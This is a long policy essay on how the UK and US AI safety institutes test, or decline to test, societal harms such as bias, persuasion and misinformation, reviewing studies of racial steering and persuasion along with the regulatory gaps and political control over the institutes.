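The Ada Lovelace Institute reached a similar conclusion after interviewing 16 experts from AI companies, testing firms, universities and civil society in early 2024. Its report *Under the radar?* (2024) argues that the safety of a general-purpose model "cannot be tested in a vacuum", because it depends on the users, the interface and the tools the model can reach. A company that builds on a model can also change the model's behaviour unpredictably by training it further, and may override its safety features. This argument doesn't depend on how capable a model is, so the large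 improvements in models since those interviews don't weaken it.

The objection applies to security tests too, since a laboratory test of a model's answers about viruses doesn't show that a terrorist could make a virus. But security testers mostly look for the most a model can do. If experts who try hard can't get useful help with a weapon, an amateur probably can't either. This reasoning doesn't work for discrimination. A determined tester can probably get most models to produce something prejudiced, but that is weak evidence of how they behave in ordinary use, and a model that treats people equally in a hundred settings may not do so in the next one.

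### Benchmarks and red-teaming

The cheapest method is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that testers put to every model to compare their scores. To test for bias, the questions might describe a nurse and a surgeon without giving their sex, and testers would count how often the model assumes that the surgeon is a man. Testers can run thousands of these questions on an unreleased model in a day.

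The Ada Lovelace Institute found several weaknesses in benchmarks. A developer may have trained the model on the questions, small changes in wording can change the answers, and fixed questions are a poor test of how a model behaves in a long conversation. Governments can deal with the problem of models trained on the questions by keeping some tests secret, as the Ada Lovelace Institute suggested. The UK institute was already doing so in early 2024, according to AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*. Secrecy suits weapons tests better than fairness tests, though, because a rejected applicant can't challenge a finding that a model is fair without knowing how the testers reached it.

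Red-teamers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. To red-team across languages, an institute would recruit native speakers, give them all the same list of harms, have them attack the model in English and in their own language, and compare how often they succeed. They might find prejudice that an English-speaking team would miss, such as an insult about caste. The Ada Lovelace Institute listed different cultural contexts as a gap in existing evaluations, and found that red teams lacked diversity and were expensive and hard to recruit. The institutes' international network could share this work more easily than one country could do it alone. But red-teamers look for the worst a model will produce, so their success rate doesn't show how often ordinary users encounter these harms.

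### Paired prompts and racial steering

Fair-housing groups have long sent matched pairs of testers to estate agents. The testers have similar incomes and needs but differ in race, and the groups compare what the agents show them. Among other things, the groups look for racial steering, which means guiding buyers towards neighbourhoods because of their race and is forbidden by the US Fair Housing Act.

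Researchers can test a chatbot in the same way. They write two prompts that differ only in a protected trait, such as race or sex, send each one many times because answers to the same prompt vary, and check whether the two sets of answers differ. Liu, So and colleagues (2024) did this with GPT-4 in *Racial Steering by Large Language Models* and found that the model tended to send black and white buyers to areas where their own race was the majority.

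Samad, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment*, extended the test to seven models for the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil-rights organisation in Washington. They asked each model to recommend five zip codes in Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles or New York to a buyer. The prompt described the buyer as black, Hispanic or white, or didn't mention race. Some prompts gave no other details, some added a preference such as a family home or a short commute, and others also told the model to infer the buyer's priorities first. They ran each combination 20 times and collected 20,160 responses. They then checked, for example, whether a model recommended a zip code to black buyers more often when the zip code had more black residents.

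Some models did steer buyers, but unevenly. When the prompt gave only the buyer's race, generally only one of the seven models steered black buyers in Chicago, Houston and New York, but more did in Los Angeles. Adding a preference usually increased the number of models that steered. In Chicago, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 directed black families to mostly black areas of the South Side, many of them poor, but recommended mainly the better-off North Side to other families with the same preferences. In Houston, adding preferences reversed the direction of steering for black buyers.

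Samad and colleagues conclude that steering is "not an intrinsic property of a model" and depends on the buyer, the stated preference and the city. The four researchers found unequal treatment without involving real buyers, so laboratory tests can detect some discrimination. But their findings also partly support the objection about context, because an institute that tested only Houston would have reached a different conclusion from one that tested only Chicago. Its staff would need advice from people who know the local housing market.

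The study has other limits. The models were already old when the paper appeared, and the prompts stated the buyer's race outright, whereas a chatbot would more often infer it from a name or earlier conversations. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026) points out that studies of this kind score neighbourhoods rather than actual homes, so they can't show whether a chatbot passed over a better listing. The task also matters. In *Assessing Sources of Bias* (2025), from an earlier phase of the project, Samad, Lam and colleagues had models write advertisements for 800 properties and found that cues about race and location barely changed how positive the text was.

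Campaigners have described the results in broader terms. In September 2026, nine organisations, including Common Cause and the National Fair Housing Alliance, told Senate leaders that leading commercial models steer black buyers to areas of lower economic opportunity (Common Cause and others, 2026). That is true of some models in some cities. If a public institute published figures for each current model and city, such claims would be easier to check and harder for companies to dismiss.

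But paired prompts would miss the problem in the hiring example. A model that ignores race gives the same score to two CVs that differ only in race, so it passes the paired test. It may still score group B three points lower on average because it marks down something more common in that group, such as career breaks. To find this kind of disparate impact, a tester needs real applicants' scores, which the employer has.

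### Testing with ordinary users

Field tests are meant to show what happens when people use a system for their own purposes. Testers give volunteers an everyday task, let them talk to the system for as long as they like, and then ask them how it went. Experts label the conversations for problems. NIST has tried this in a pilot, described in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025). Five organisations submitted seven applications for three tasks: discussing a television series without spoilers, planning a meal around dietary needs, and planning a trip. The researchers tested the applications with fixed prompts, red-teamers and ordinary users.

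NIST (2025) published example scores for three of the applications, on a scale where 10 is the highest risk.

| Application | Fixed prompts | Red-teamers | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warns that scores for different applications aren't comparable, but the scores within each row are informative. The television guide did worse with ordinary users than on fixed prompts, and the meal planner did much better. A benchmark could therefore have made an application look safer or more dangerous than it was in use.

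The evidence is thin, because the pilot covered only 508 conversations and users' ratings counted towards just two of the three columns. The experts also found the conversations hard to judge, and in 111 of 741 initial assessments they could not decide whether an application had broken its rules.

The pilot also did not directly test for discrimination. NIST told its red-teamers that the meal task stood in for risks of personalisation "such as harmful bias", but forgetting a user's nut allergy does not involve treating anyone worse because of their race. The pilot was a useful trial of a method that somebody still has to apply to hiring or benefits. NIST has continued the work, and in September 2026 it published a manual for planning such evaluations.

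### Experiments on persuasion

Persuasion is easier to test than hiring because its immediate effect happens during the conversation, so researchers can recreate most of the relevant conditions with volunteers. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Several of the researchers worked at the UK institute, and *Science* later published the results.

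Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 models, and rated it again. The researchers told the model which side to argue and gave it one of eight strategies at random. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The effect, measured as the difference between the groups' final ratings, averaged 9.4 points. A month after the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

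The researchers also checked the models' factual claims. The most persuasive strategy was to supply a lot of facts and evidence, which was 27% more effective than simply telling the model to be persuasive. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o followed this strategy, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other strategies. The institute was therefore also measuring misinformation, which ministers had left out of their description of its remit.

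A company's next update, or an outsider with a modest computer, could make an institute's pre-release measurement of a model's persuasiveness out of date. Two versions of GPT-4o, probably the same size but with different later stages of training, differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points. The researchers' estimates suggest that training a larger model with a hundred times as much computing power would add less than that. The researchers also raised a small, openly available model from about 6 points to about 9 by using a system that picked the most promising of several replies.

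In June 2026 the institute's researchers and their colleagues published *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 18,978 conversations. Ordinary people shifted opinions by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, elite debaters by 8.3 and AI models by about 14. The debaters had chosen the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. When the researchers limited a model to replies of human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The advantage came from an interface that let the model send long replies almost instantly, so even persuasion depends on context.

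In a separate experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to the AI model raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. This is better evidence than a change on a rating scale because people gave up real money, although the amounts were small.

Most of these effects faded. The team contacted participants again in September 2026, and among those who replied about political issues, the effect of the AI conversations had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. The team could no longer detect an effect from the human persuaders or any effect on donations. An institute that measured only the immediate shift would have reported an effect almost seven times as large as the one that lasted. The immediate figure might still be the right one for a scam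 or a conversation just before an election, where the damage happens quickly.

The participants were also paid to take part. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* acknowledges that people may not choose such long, detailed political conversations in ordinary life, and found little evidence in late 2025 of large-scale malicious persuasion using AI. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues cited reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations were using AI to talk to voters. Researchers have to study real use to find out how much this matters. AISI has done some of this work, including a study of how people use AI to find political information.

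### What to test before release, and what to test in use

The evidence suggests the following division. None of these studies tested harms to privacy, emotional dependence or job losses, so those entries are inferences from the nature of the harm.

| Harm | What testers can learn before release | What they can learn only in use |
|---|---|---|
| Political persuasion | How far a conversation shifts opinions, and how accurate the model's claims are | Who uses it to persuade people, and whether those people keep talking |
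| Unequal treatment | Whether answers to common requests change with a stated race or sex | Whether they change for real users, whose race or sex the system may infer |
| Unequal outcomes in hiring | Whether scores differ between groups on sample applications | Selection rates at an employer's own cut-off |
| Loss of privacy | Whether the model reveals personal details from its training data | What companies do with users' conversations |
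| Emotional dependence | How volunteers respond over days or weeks | How users' lives change over months or years |
| Effects on jobs | Which tasks the model can do | Whether employers cut posts or wages |

An institute could therefore reasonably be asked to measure societal harms, but not to certify that a model is free of them. From a good result on paired prompts, an employer could conclude only that the model passed those tests. The Ada Lovelace Institute took a similar view of evaluations in general. It considered them most useful for exploring risks and setting priorities, less useful for investigating a particular model, and least ready to serve as a compulsory safety test before sale.

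Leaving bias out of the UK institute's work is hard to justify on technical grounds. Its staff already run persuasion experiments that are much larger and more difficult than the housing study, which needed only a small team and access to ordinary commercial models. The institute once thought such work feasible, since in February 2024 AISI described its first major project as "the sociotechnical evaluation of frontier AI systems", which means studying a system together with the people who use it. Adding paired prompts for hiring, housing and benefits to its pre-release tests would take few resources.

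The technical objection is strongest against asking a central institute to find out whether hiring software is discriminating in practice, because the institute doesn't have employers' records and has no power to demand them. It could instead design the test and leave a regulator or an employer to run it on real data. The design could specify, for example, how to calculate selection rates across a range of cut-offs and how many applicants the calculation needs. For much the same reason, the Ada Lovelace Institute recommended evaluations that suit the needs of specific regulators. This division of work would succeed only if a regulator wanted the test and had the staff to use it.

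## Do regulators and existing laws cover what the institutes leave out?

Regulators and existing laws cover part of what the institutes leave out. In both Britain and the US, an employer or bank that discriminates through software breaks the law just as if a manager had done it. But British regulators have almost no say over a model before its release, and the US government has largely stopped enforcing one of the rules that matter most for AI. When Peter Kyle dropped bias from the UK institute's remit, he told Parliament that his department dealt with it elsewhere. In practice, bias is mostly left to general laws, whose enforcers rarely see a model before it reaches customers.

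### Regulation at the point of use

The British government regulates most AI at the point of use. The law for each activity applies to whoever carries it out, with or without AI, and the company that built the underlying model has few duties of its own. Baroness Lloyd, a technology minister, defended this approach in a Lords debate in June 2026, arguing that AI has many uses and that existing regulators already understand the risks and competition in their own sectors (Hansard, 2026).

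Discrimination falls mainly under the Equality Act 2010, which binds employers, lenders, landlords and most other service providers. The Act bans treating people worse because of race, sex, age, disability or one of five other characteristics. It also bans indirect discrimination, where a rule that applies to everybody puts one group at a disadvantage and the organisation can't justify it. A hiring model that scores one group three points lower on average could break this second ban even if the employer meant no harm. A rejected applicant can go to a tribunal, and once she shows facts that point to discrimination, the employer has to disprove it. But she is unlikely to have those facts if she doesn't know that software scored her, let alone how it scored everyone else.

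Under the public sector equality duty, public bodies must also consider how their policies affect people with these characteristics. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached the duty by using facial recognition without checking whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had refused, for commercial reasons, to give details of its training data, but the judges held that this didn't excuse the force. The duty can therefore require a public body to check a supplier's software for bias, but it doesn't apply to private companies.

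The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law. If a machine alone makes a significant decision about someone, that person has a right to know about it, contest it and have a human intervene. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows organisations to make such decisions in more situations but keeps these rights.

Sector regulators supply the rest, and some have got results. When Meta launched its AI agent, Muse, in Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority reminded businesses that consumer law applies fully to AI products. It also reported that Meta had made Muse's terms fairer, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*. This is good evidence for the ministers' approach, because a regulator got a large AI company to change its terms without a new statute. However, bias in a model is harder to check from outside than contract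 terms are.

Coverage is also uneven. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that at least 13 regulators have some responsibility for AI. But Computer Weekly also reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told Parliament in October 2025 that employment, recruitment and large parts of the public sector had no regulator. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) can act against employers, but it doesn't supervise recruiters the way the Financial Conduct Authority supervises banks.

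### What ministers told Parliament

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 25 February 2026 that liability under existing law is the same for AI as for any other statistical method (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). When Baroness Chakrabarti asked which regulators could block a system before deployment, he could cite only the legal conditions on automated decisions. He accepted that most regulators check compliance after release. Ofcom, the ICO and the EHRC had already told the committee that none of them could approve or refuse a new AI product.

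Narayan then cited the UK institute as part of the answer, because it assesses models before release and helps developers reduce the risks. That fairly describes how the system works for cyberattacks, but it is circular for discrimination. Kyle had told critics that the rest of government would handle bias, and Narayan told the committee that the institute would handle checks before release, but neither arrangement gives any public body the job of examining a new model for bias.

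Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee, asked whether the government had ever analysed the gaps in AI regulation, as MPs had requested in 2023. Narayan said he had "not seen a single look" at the whole subject. His department had found one gap in the Online Safety Act and had sought powers to close it. The Act didn't cover chatbots that neither search the live web nor connect users with one another. He couldn't say whether regulators outside his department had done similar reviews. In January ministers had asked 19 regulators how they planned to enable safe innovation with AI, but not what they were unable to do.

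Lord Murray raised a case in which the law applied but failed for a time. In 2024 it emerged that an algorithm the Department for Work and Pensions was using to flag possible benefit fraud produced discriminatory results. The department was subject to the equality duty, but Murray said the government had learned of the problem only because campaign groups challenged it. Narayan couldn't remember whether the system was AI or a simpler statistical model, and promised to write.

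### What the Fairness Innovation Challenge was

In 2025 Kyle named only one programme specifically on bias, the Fairness Innovation Challenge. His department ran this grant competition with Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, and brought in the ICO and the EHRC to advise. The four winners were announced in May 2024. King's College London worked on healthcare, the Open University on higher education, the Alan Turing Institute on finance, and a small company called Coefficient Systems on recruitment.

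The Challenge was a reasonable research project but a poor substitute for a public body responsible for bias. Kyle listed no results from it in his statement, AI Security Institute, and even complete success would have produced four methods that nobody was obliged to use. A better way to screen CVs would not help people who apply to a company that keeps its old software. The regulators may have learned something from advising the winners, which could help them write guidance. But the Challenge was small. Its grants averaged about £125,000 each, and the UK institute received extra money in October 2026 worth more than 200 times the whole fund.

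### The Joint Committee's report

The Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* on 14 September 2026, after ten evidence sessions and more than 70 written submissions. The committee described the law as "patchy and confused" and said the law puts responsibility in the wrong place. Developers can pass liability on to customers who have less money and are less able to find a fault. The committee heard about systems that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect black and minority ethnic people, and others that flag workers for discipline without reasonable cause.

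The members called for an AI Bill with stricter rules for riskier systems. Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026) lists the main proposals:

- bans on uses that are incompatible with human rights, possibly including subliminal techniques and some profiling
- approval before release or deployment for some high-risk systems
- checks for human rights risks by everyone who designs, develops or uses a system
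- a duty to tell people when AI is used in systems that could significantly affect them
- a single independent oversight body with power to set codes of practice and punish wrongdoing.

They also thought that having a person sign off a machine's decision isn't enough if that person lacks the information or independence to disagree with it.

Some regulators were less worried about the law. The ICO told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), writing for the law firm Brabners in *AI & Human Rights*, warn that a single body might not understand how AI is used in fields as different as healthcare and legal services. Lord Harper, a Conservative peer, would prefer a short law requiring existing regulators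 to apply common principles.

The worry about expertise is a good reason not to replace the sector regulators. It is a weaker objection to a body that covers fields no regulator supervises, such as recruitment, and examines the models that every sector buys. Harper's law would not help much in recruitment either, since it would give new duties only to existing regulators.

In November a second committee, the Commons business committee, proposed a different regulator. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* lists ten weaknesses the committee found, including the lack of guaranteed access to models and the lack of compulsory incident reports. The list does not mention discrimination, although better routes to redress would help its victims. If ministers created only this regulator, they could fill most of the safety gaps and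 still leave bias to the Equality Act.

The UK government's response to the Joint Committee on Human Rights was due by 14 November, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* records that the deadline passed without any commitment. Society for Computers & Law reported that when the government responded later that month, it didn't commit to an AI Bill, a statutory oversight body or a statutory footing for the institute. The government said it would keep the current framework under review.

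### The United States

American anti-discrimination law also applies to AI without mentioning it. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act covers hiring, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers lending, and the Fair Housing Act covers homes and mortgages. The main enforcers are the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and the housing department. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also act against unfair or deceptive practices in most industries. In 2023 it obtained a five-year ban on facial recognition surveillance by the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. It had alleged that the system wrongly flagged shoppers as thieves, and did so more often in black and Asian areas.

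Federal enforcement has weakened since. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to cases based on disparate impact, the American counterpart of indirect discrimination. The EEOC told its staff to close pending complaints of this kind by the end of September, and in November the CFPB proposed removing disparate impact from its lending rules. This matters especially for AI because software has no motive, so the pattern of its results is often the only evidence of discrimination.

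The president can't abolish the rule where Congress has written it into law, as it did for employment in 1991, so rejected applicants can still sue. Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software screens applicants for many employers, claiming that the software discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday denied this. In 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. The ruling offers a way to hold the software's supplier responsible as well as the company that uses it, which is what the British committee wanted from new legislation.

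Some states have written rules for AI itself. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and required them to tell people when they use it. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024, covering loans and housing as well as jobs, but postponed it before it took effect. New York City makes employers who use automated hiring tools commission a bias audit every year and publish a summary that compares selection rates by race and sex. This requirement is very close to the test that an institute might design for a regulator to run. But employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, and *Null Compliance* (2024), a study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, found published audits from only 18 of the 391 employers it checked.

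The White House and many technology companies want federal preemption, a national law that would override state AI laws. They argue that companies, especially small ones, can't follow fifty sets of rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told his advisers to draft a preemption law. He singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which he said might force models to give false results. He told the advisers to exempt state child safety laws, but made no such exception for discrimination laws.

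Civil-rights groups, including the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, opposed the moratorium. The burden on small companies is real, and a strong national rule could protect people in the many states that have no AI law. But the moratorium would have suspended state laws without offering any federal protection in return. Federal agencies are retreating from disparate impact, and preemption could also remove the state rules that still address it.

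### Where the gaps are

The table covers Britain and the US. "By agreement" means that a developer can refuse.

| Harm | Who has legal authority | Who can examine a model before release | Who must publish findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring | UK: EHRC, ICO and tribunals. US: EEOC, courts and some states | No regulator by right. The UK institute has access by agreement, but bias is outside its focus | New York City employers, in audit summaries. No British equivalent |
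| Biased lending | UK: Financial Conduct Authority, EHRC, ICO and courts. US: CFPB, bank regulators, courts and states | No regulator by right, though supervisors can examine how a lender uses a model | US mortgage lenders report outcomes by race, and the government publishes the data. No British equivalent |
| Misinformation | UK: Ofcom, mainly for illegal content. US: no general regulator; some states restrict election deepfakes | The UK institute, by agreement | Large platforms, when Ofcom requires transparency reports. No model developer |
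| Emotional dependence on chatbots | UK: Ofcom and consumer law, both in part. US: FTC and some states | The UK institute, by agreement | Operators of companion chatbots in California must report crisis referrals from July 2027 |

Hiring law is strong but poorly enforced. Adding bias to an institute's remit would give employers an early warning about a model, which they can't get now, but it wouldn't show whether a particular employer is turning away too many older applicants. A regulator that could demand selection rates would do more, though New York's experience suggests that somebody has to check compliance. A government that can fund only one of these should choose the regulator.

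Lending has the smallest gap because supervisors already inspect banks. Outsiders can also use the American mortgage data to look for discrimination without anyone's permission. Britain could adopt the same disclosure requirement without involving its institute.

A wider remit would help most with misinformation. Regulators have little authority over it, for the good reason that few people want officials deciding which lawful statements are true. An institute can measure how often a model's claims are accurate without stopping anybody from speaking, and the British institute already has the methods. Ministers would only have to confirm that this work is within its remit and that it should publish the results.

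Dealing with emotional dependence on chatbots takes both an institute and a regulator. The UK institute can study how volunteers respond to a chatbot before its release, but it can't make a company change a design that keeps lonely people talking. Ofcom's powers mostly concern illegal content and content harmful to children, so they do little for an adult who has come to depend on a chatbot that never says anything unlawful. In the US, the FTC ordered seven companies in September 2025 to hand over information about how their companion chatbots affect children and teenagers. The UK institute has no power to demand such information, and would still need a regulator to act on it.

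## Should the institutes have legal powers and independence?

The case for establishing the institutes in law and requiring them to publish their findings is strong in both the US and Britain. The case for requiring companies to submit their models is stronger in the US, because a British law could hardly apply to an American model that isn't sold in Britain. Lawmakers have done the least to make the institutes independent of politicians, though this may be the most important change.

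Campaigners often make these demands together, but an institute can meet one without meeting the others. A statutory footing means a legislature has written the institute's existence and tasks into law. Compulsory testing means a company must hand over a model for testing. Publication lets outsiders read the results. Freedom from political direction means ministers or presidential advisers can't tell the staff what to find, or dismiss a director whose findings they dislike. Congress could, for example, set up a permanent body whose results stay secret, and the UK institute publishes a good deal without any statute.

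### The UK institute's interrupted access

On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to the UK institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior American official said the White House wanted to secure US systems before its partners saw the models, and that this was its policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard carried as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Andy Burnham had spent that week at the United Nations arguing that the institute should play a leading role in AI safety.

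It is unclear how much access the institute lost. Anthropic had not given it Claude Mythos 5.1, as the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, had told a parliamentary committee earlier that month, before Politico's story. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic had not given the model to any organisation outside the US. De Zoete also wrote that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Ministers never confirmed any wider loss of access.

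On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said the institute was testing the latest models, including Gemini 4 Argon from Google, which was not one of the two companies in the original reports. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days, but this matches the gap between the two newspaper reports, so the interruption itself may have started earlier.

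Britain got its access back through diplomacy. The Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying, while Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III that brought together ministers and technology executives, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Narayan was confident about testing the current models, but he accepted that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

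The episode supports compulsory testing in Britain less strongly than it seems to. Parliament could require any company that sells a frontier model in Britain to submit it to the institute first, but Anthropic could have obeyed such a law by keeping Mythos 5.1 off the British market, which it was doing anyway. If the British government ordered a company to share a model and the US government asked it not to, the company would probably side with the US, where it has most of its staff and its biggest legal risks. A British law would help more against a company that wanted to sell its model in Britain without having it tested there.

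### What British ministers have said about powers

Two UK ministers faced questions in Parliament in 2025 about giving the AI Security Institute legal powers, and neither said yes or no. In July, an MP asked whether the government planned to give the institute statutory powers. Feryal Clark, a technology minister, replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI at the point of use, and did not mention the institute in her reply. In October, a member of the Lords asked about binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd answered that the institute was committed to research on the most serious emerging risks, and she also left most regulation to the existing regulators.

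Regulating AI at the point of use leaves open who should examine a frontier model before anyone uses it, and Lloyd herself wrote that the most advanced systems pose "distinct opportunities and risks". The ministers also didn't need to treat a legal basis as a step towards regulation, because Parliament could give the institute a permanent remit and a duty to publish without letting it demand models or impose fines.

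Britain already has a body of roughly this kind. The Office for Budget Responsibility operates under an Act of Parliament and publishes economic forecasts that can embarrass the Chancellor, who can't appoint its chair without the consent of a Commons committee. The Office has no power over companies or taxes. A similar arrangement would protect the UK institute from the government, which has been generous to it so far but could change its remit, director or publication policy without a vote. In November 2026 ministers declined to commit to any statutory footing for the institute.

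### Why the US institute stopped publishing assessments

In May 2026, the Commerce Department deleted its announcement of the testing agreements with Google, xAI and Microsoft less than a week after posting it, Reuters reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). White House officials had ordered the removal while they finished an executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

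President Trump signed that order, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. Within about a week, according to the Journal's unnamed sources, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told the institute to stop publishing its assessments of models while they implemented the order. The institute kept testing models and sharing the results within the government.

The order assigned much of the institute's subject area to other agencies. Senator Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, described its main terms in a letter to the White House (Budd, 2026). The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) must develop a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. They also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency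 decides when developers and researchers may see the results.

Some officials complained to the Journal that this duplicated the institute's work. They saw the halt in publication as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over testing. His office also made the request about the UK institute three months later. The sources had an interest in the dispute, but their account fits both events.

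Secrecy can sometimes be justified. A report that a model can break into a certain kind of system might help attackers before anyone has repaired those systems. Budd accepted that such threats were serious and asked the White House to allow publication "to the extent possible". He argued that the institute's findings help American researchers and warn businesses about insecure Chinese models.

Democrats asked for explanations in August. Mark Warner and four other senators objected to the administration's opaque standards for judging whether a model threatens national security (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Nine days later Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to justify blocking the reports and removing the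 institute's directors. He was particularly concerned that the institute no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, and such findings seem unlikely to help an attacker.

The halt was partial. Khanna cites a joint assessment, published by the British and American institutes in July, of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The institutes found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyber operations. Officials had the best reason to withhold this kind of result, although outsiders could run similar tests because the model's weights are public. The US institute has also continued to publish guidance on methods. The public mainly lost official findings on how particular models perform, which a school or hospital might want before buying one.

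### Who gives the American staff their instructions

The concern about political control grew in November, when two former officials told the Associated Press that the institute reported informally to a White House office (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 2026). The officials spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House did not answer the AP's specific questions.

Burnham moved the UK institute to the Cabinet Office openly, so MPs know which ministers to question about it. Lutnick is still officially responsible for the US institute, but someone else may be informally deciding what its staff work on. A member of Congress who wants to know why a report never appeared could easily question the wrong person.

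Three civil society organisations had different worries about this. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute in New York, objected to the administration presenting AI safety as a national security matter that calls for executive discretion and secrecy. He pointed to the leaders of the new Super Intelligence Force, who include the director of national intelligence and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The force answers directly to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Toh thinks this approach overshadows consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. His objection is the closest of the three to the argument for a broad remit, because officials can justify secrecy much more easily for bioweapons than for discrimination.

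Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit that works on civil rights and technology, asked what government testers are for if the largest companies also evaluate themselves or hire outside firms. One reason to have government testers is that companies can limit what outside firms see and stop using them. Koepke's question is still hard to answer while testing remains voluntary, because a company can also leave its agreement with the institute. The Federation of American Scientists was more concerned about keeping party politics out of appointments.

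The institute's staff also have a weaker rule to rely on if someone presses them to change a result. On 19 August the Commerce Department removed the ban on political interference from its scientific integrity policy, without announcing the change. WVIA's *Warren demands Trump officials explain removing a ban on interference in census* (2026) reports that the new text no longer lists protection from inappropriate influence among the hallmarks of scientific integrity. The argument over this change has mostly been about the census, but Wyden (2026), a Democratic senator, named NIST among the bodies at risk and argued that the department may have violated Trump's own 2025 order on scientific standards. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered any of the institute's findings, but outsiders would find it difficult to tell because the institute has stopped publishing most of them.

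### What campaigners asked for in 2026

The main American demands of 2026 would have given the government more power over AI companies, but most of these demands concerned only a few severe risks.

On 11 May Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the administration to test upcoming frontier models for their ability to help with cyberattacks and weapons. A company whose model failed the review would be unable to win government contracts. As CNA reported, the group wanted the US institute to lead the writing of mandatory requirements and Congress to create a permanent enforcement office in the Commerce Department. The rules would apply to a company that met either of two conditions:

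- it spends at least $100 million a year on computing power to train frontier models
- it earns at least $500 million a year from AI products and services.

The revenue condition would apply to a successful company that trains its models cheaply, but a small laboratory that trained a dangerous model efficiently and gave it away could still fall below both thresholds. The penalty, loss of federal contracts, would matter a great deal to a defence supplier but not to a company that sells only to consumers. The proposal did not cover societal harms.

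That same month, conservative organisations led by Humans First asked Trump to go further and order safety tests for every frontier model before its release. The signatories included Amy Kremer, a Tea Party organiser who chairs Humans First; Trump's former strategist Stephen Bannon; people from the Future of Life Institute and the Institute for Family Studies; and dozens of pastors and local activists. The signatories compared powerful models to nuclear material and aircraft, which companies can't handle or sell without official approval.

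The Humans First letter covered more harms than the proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* lists election integrity, targeted disinformation and automated fraud among the signatories' concerns, along with cyberattacks and biological threats. Two years earlier, Republicans had attacked NIST for studying disinformation. The article does not mention discrimination. The signatories sought an executive order, which is quick to issue, but the next president could revoke it, and companies might challenge in court whether a president can impose such tests without Congress.

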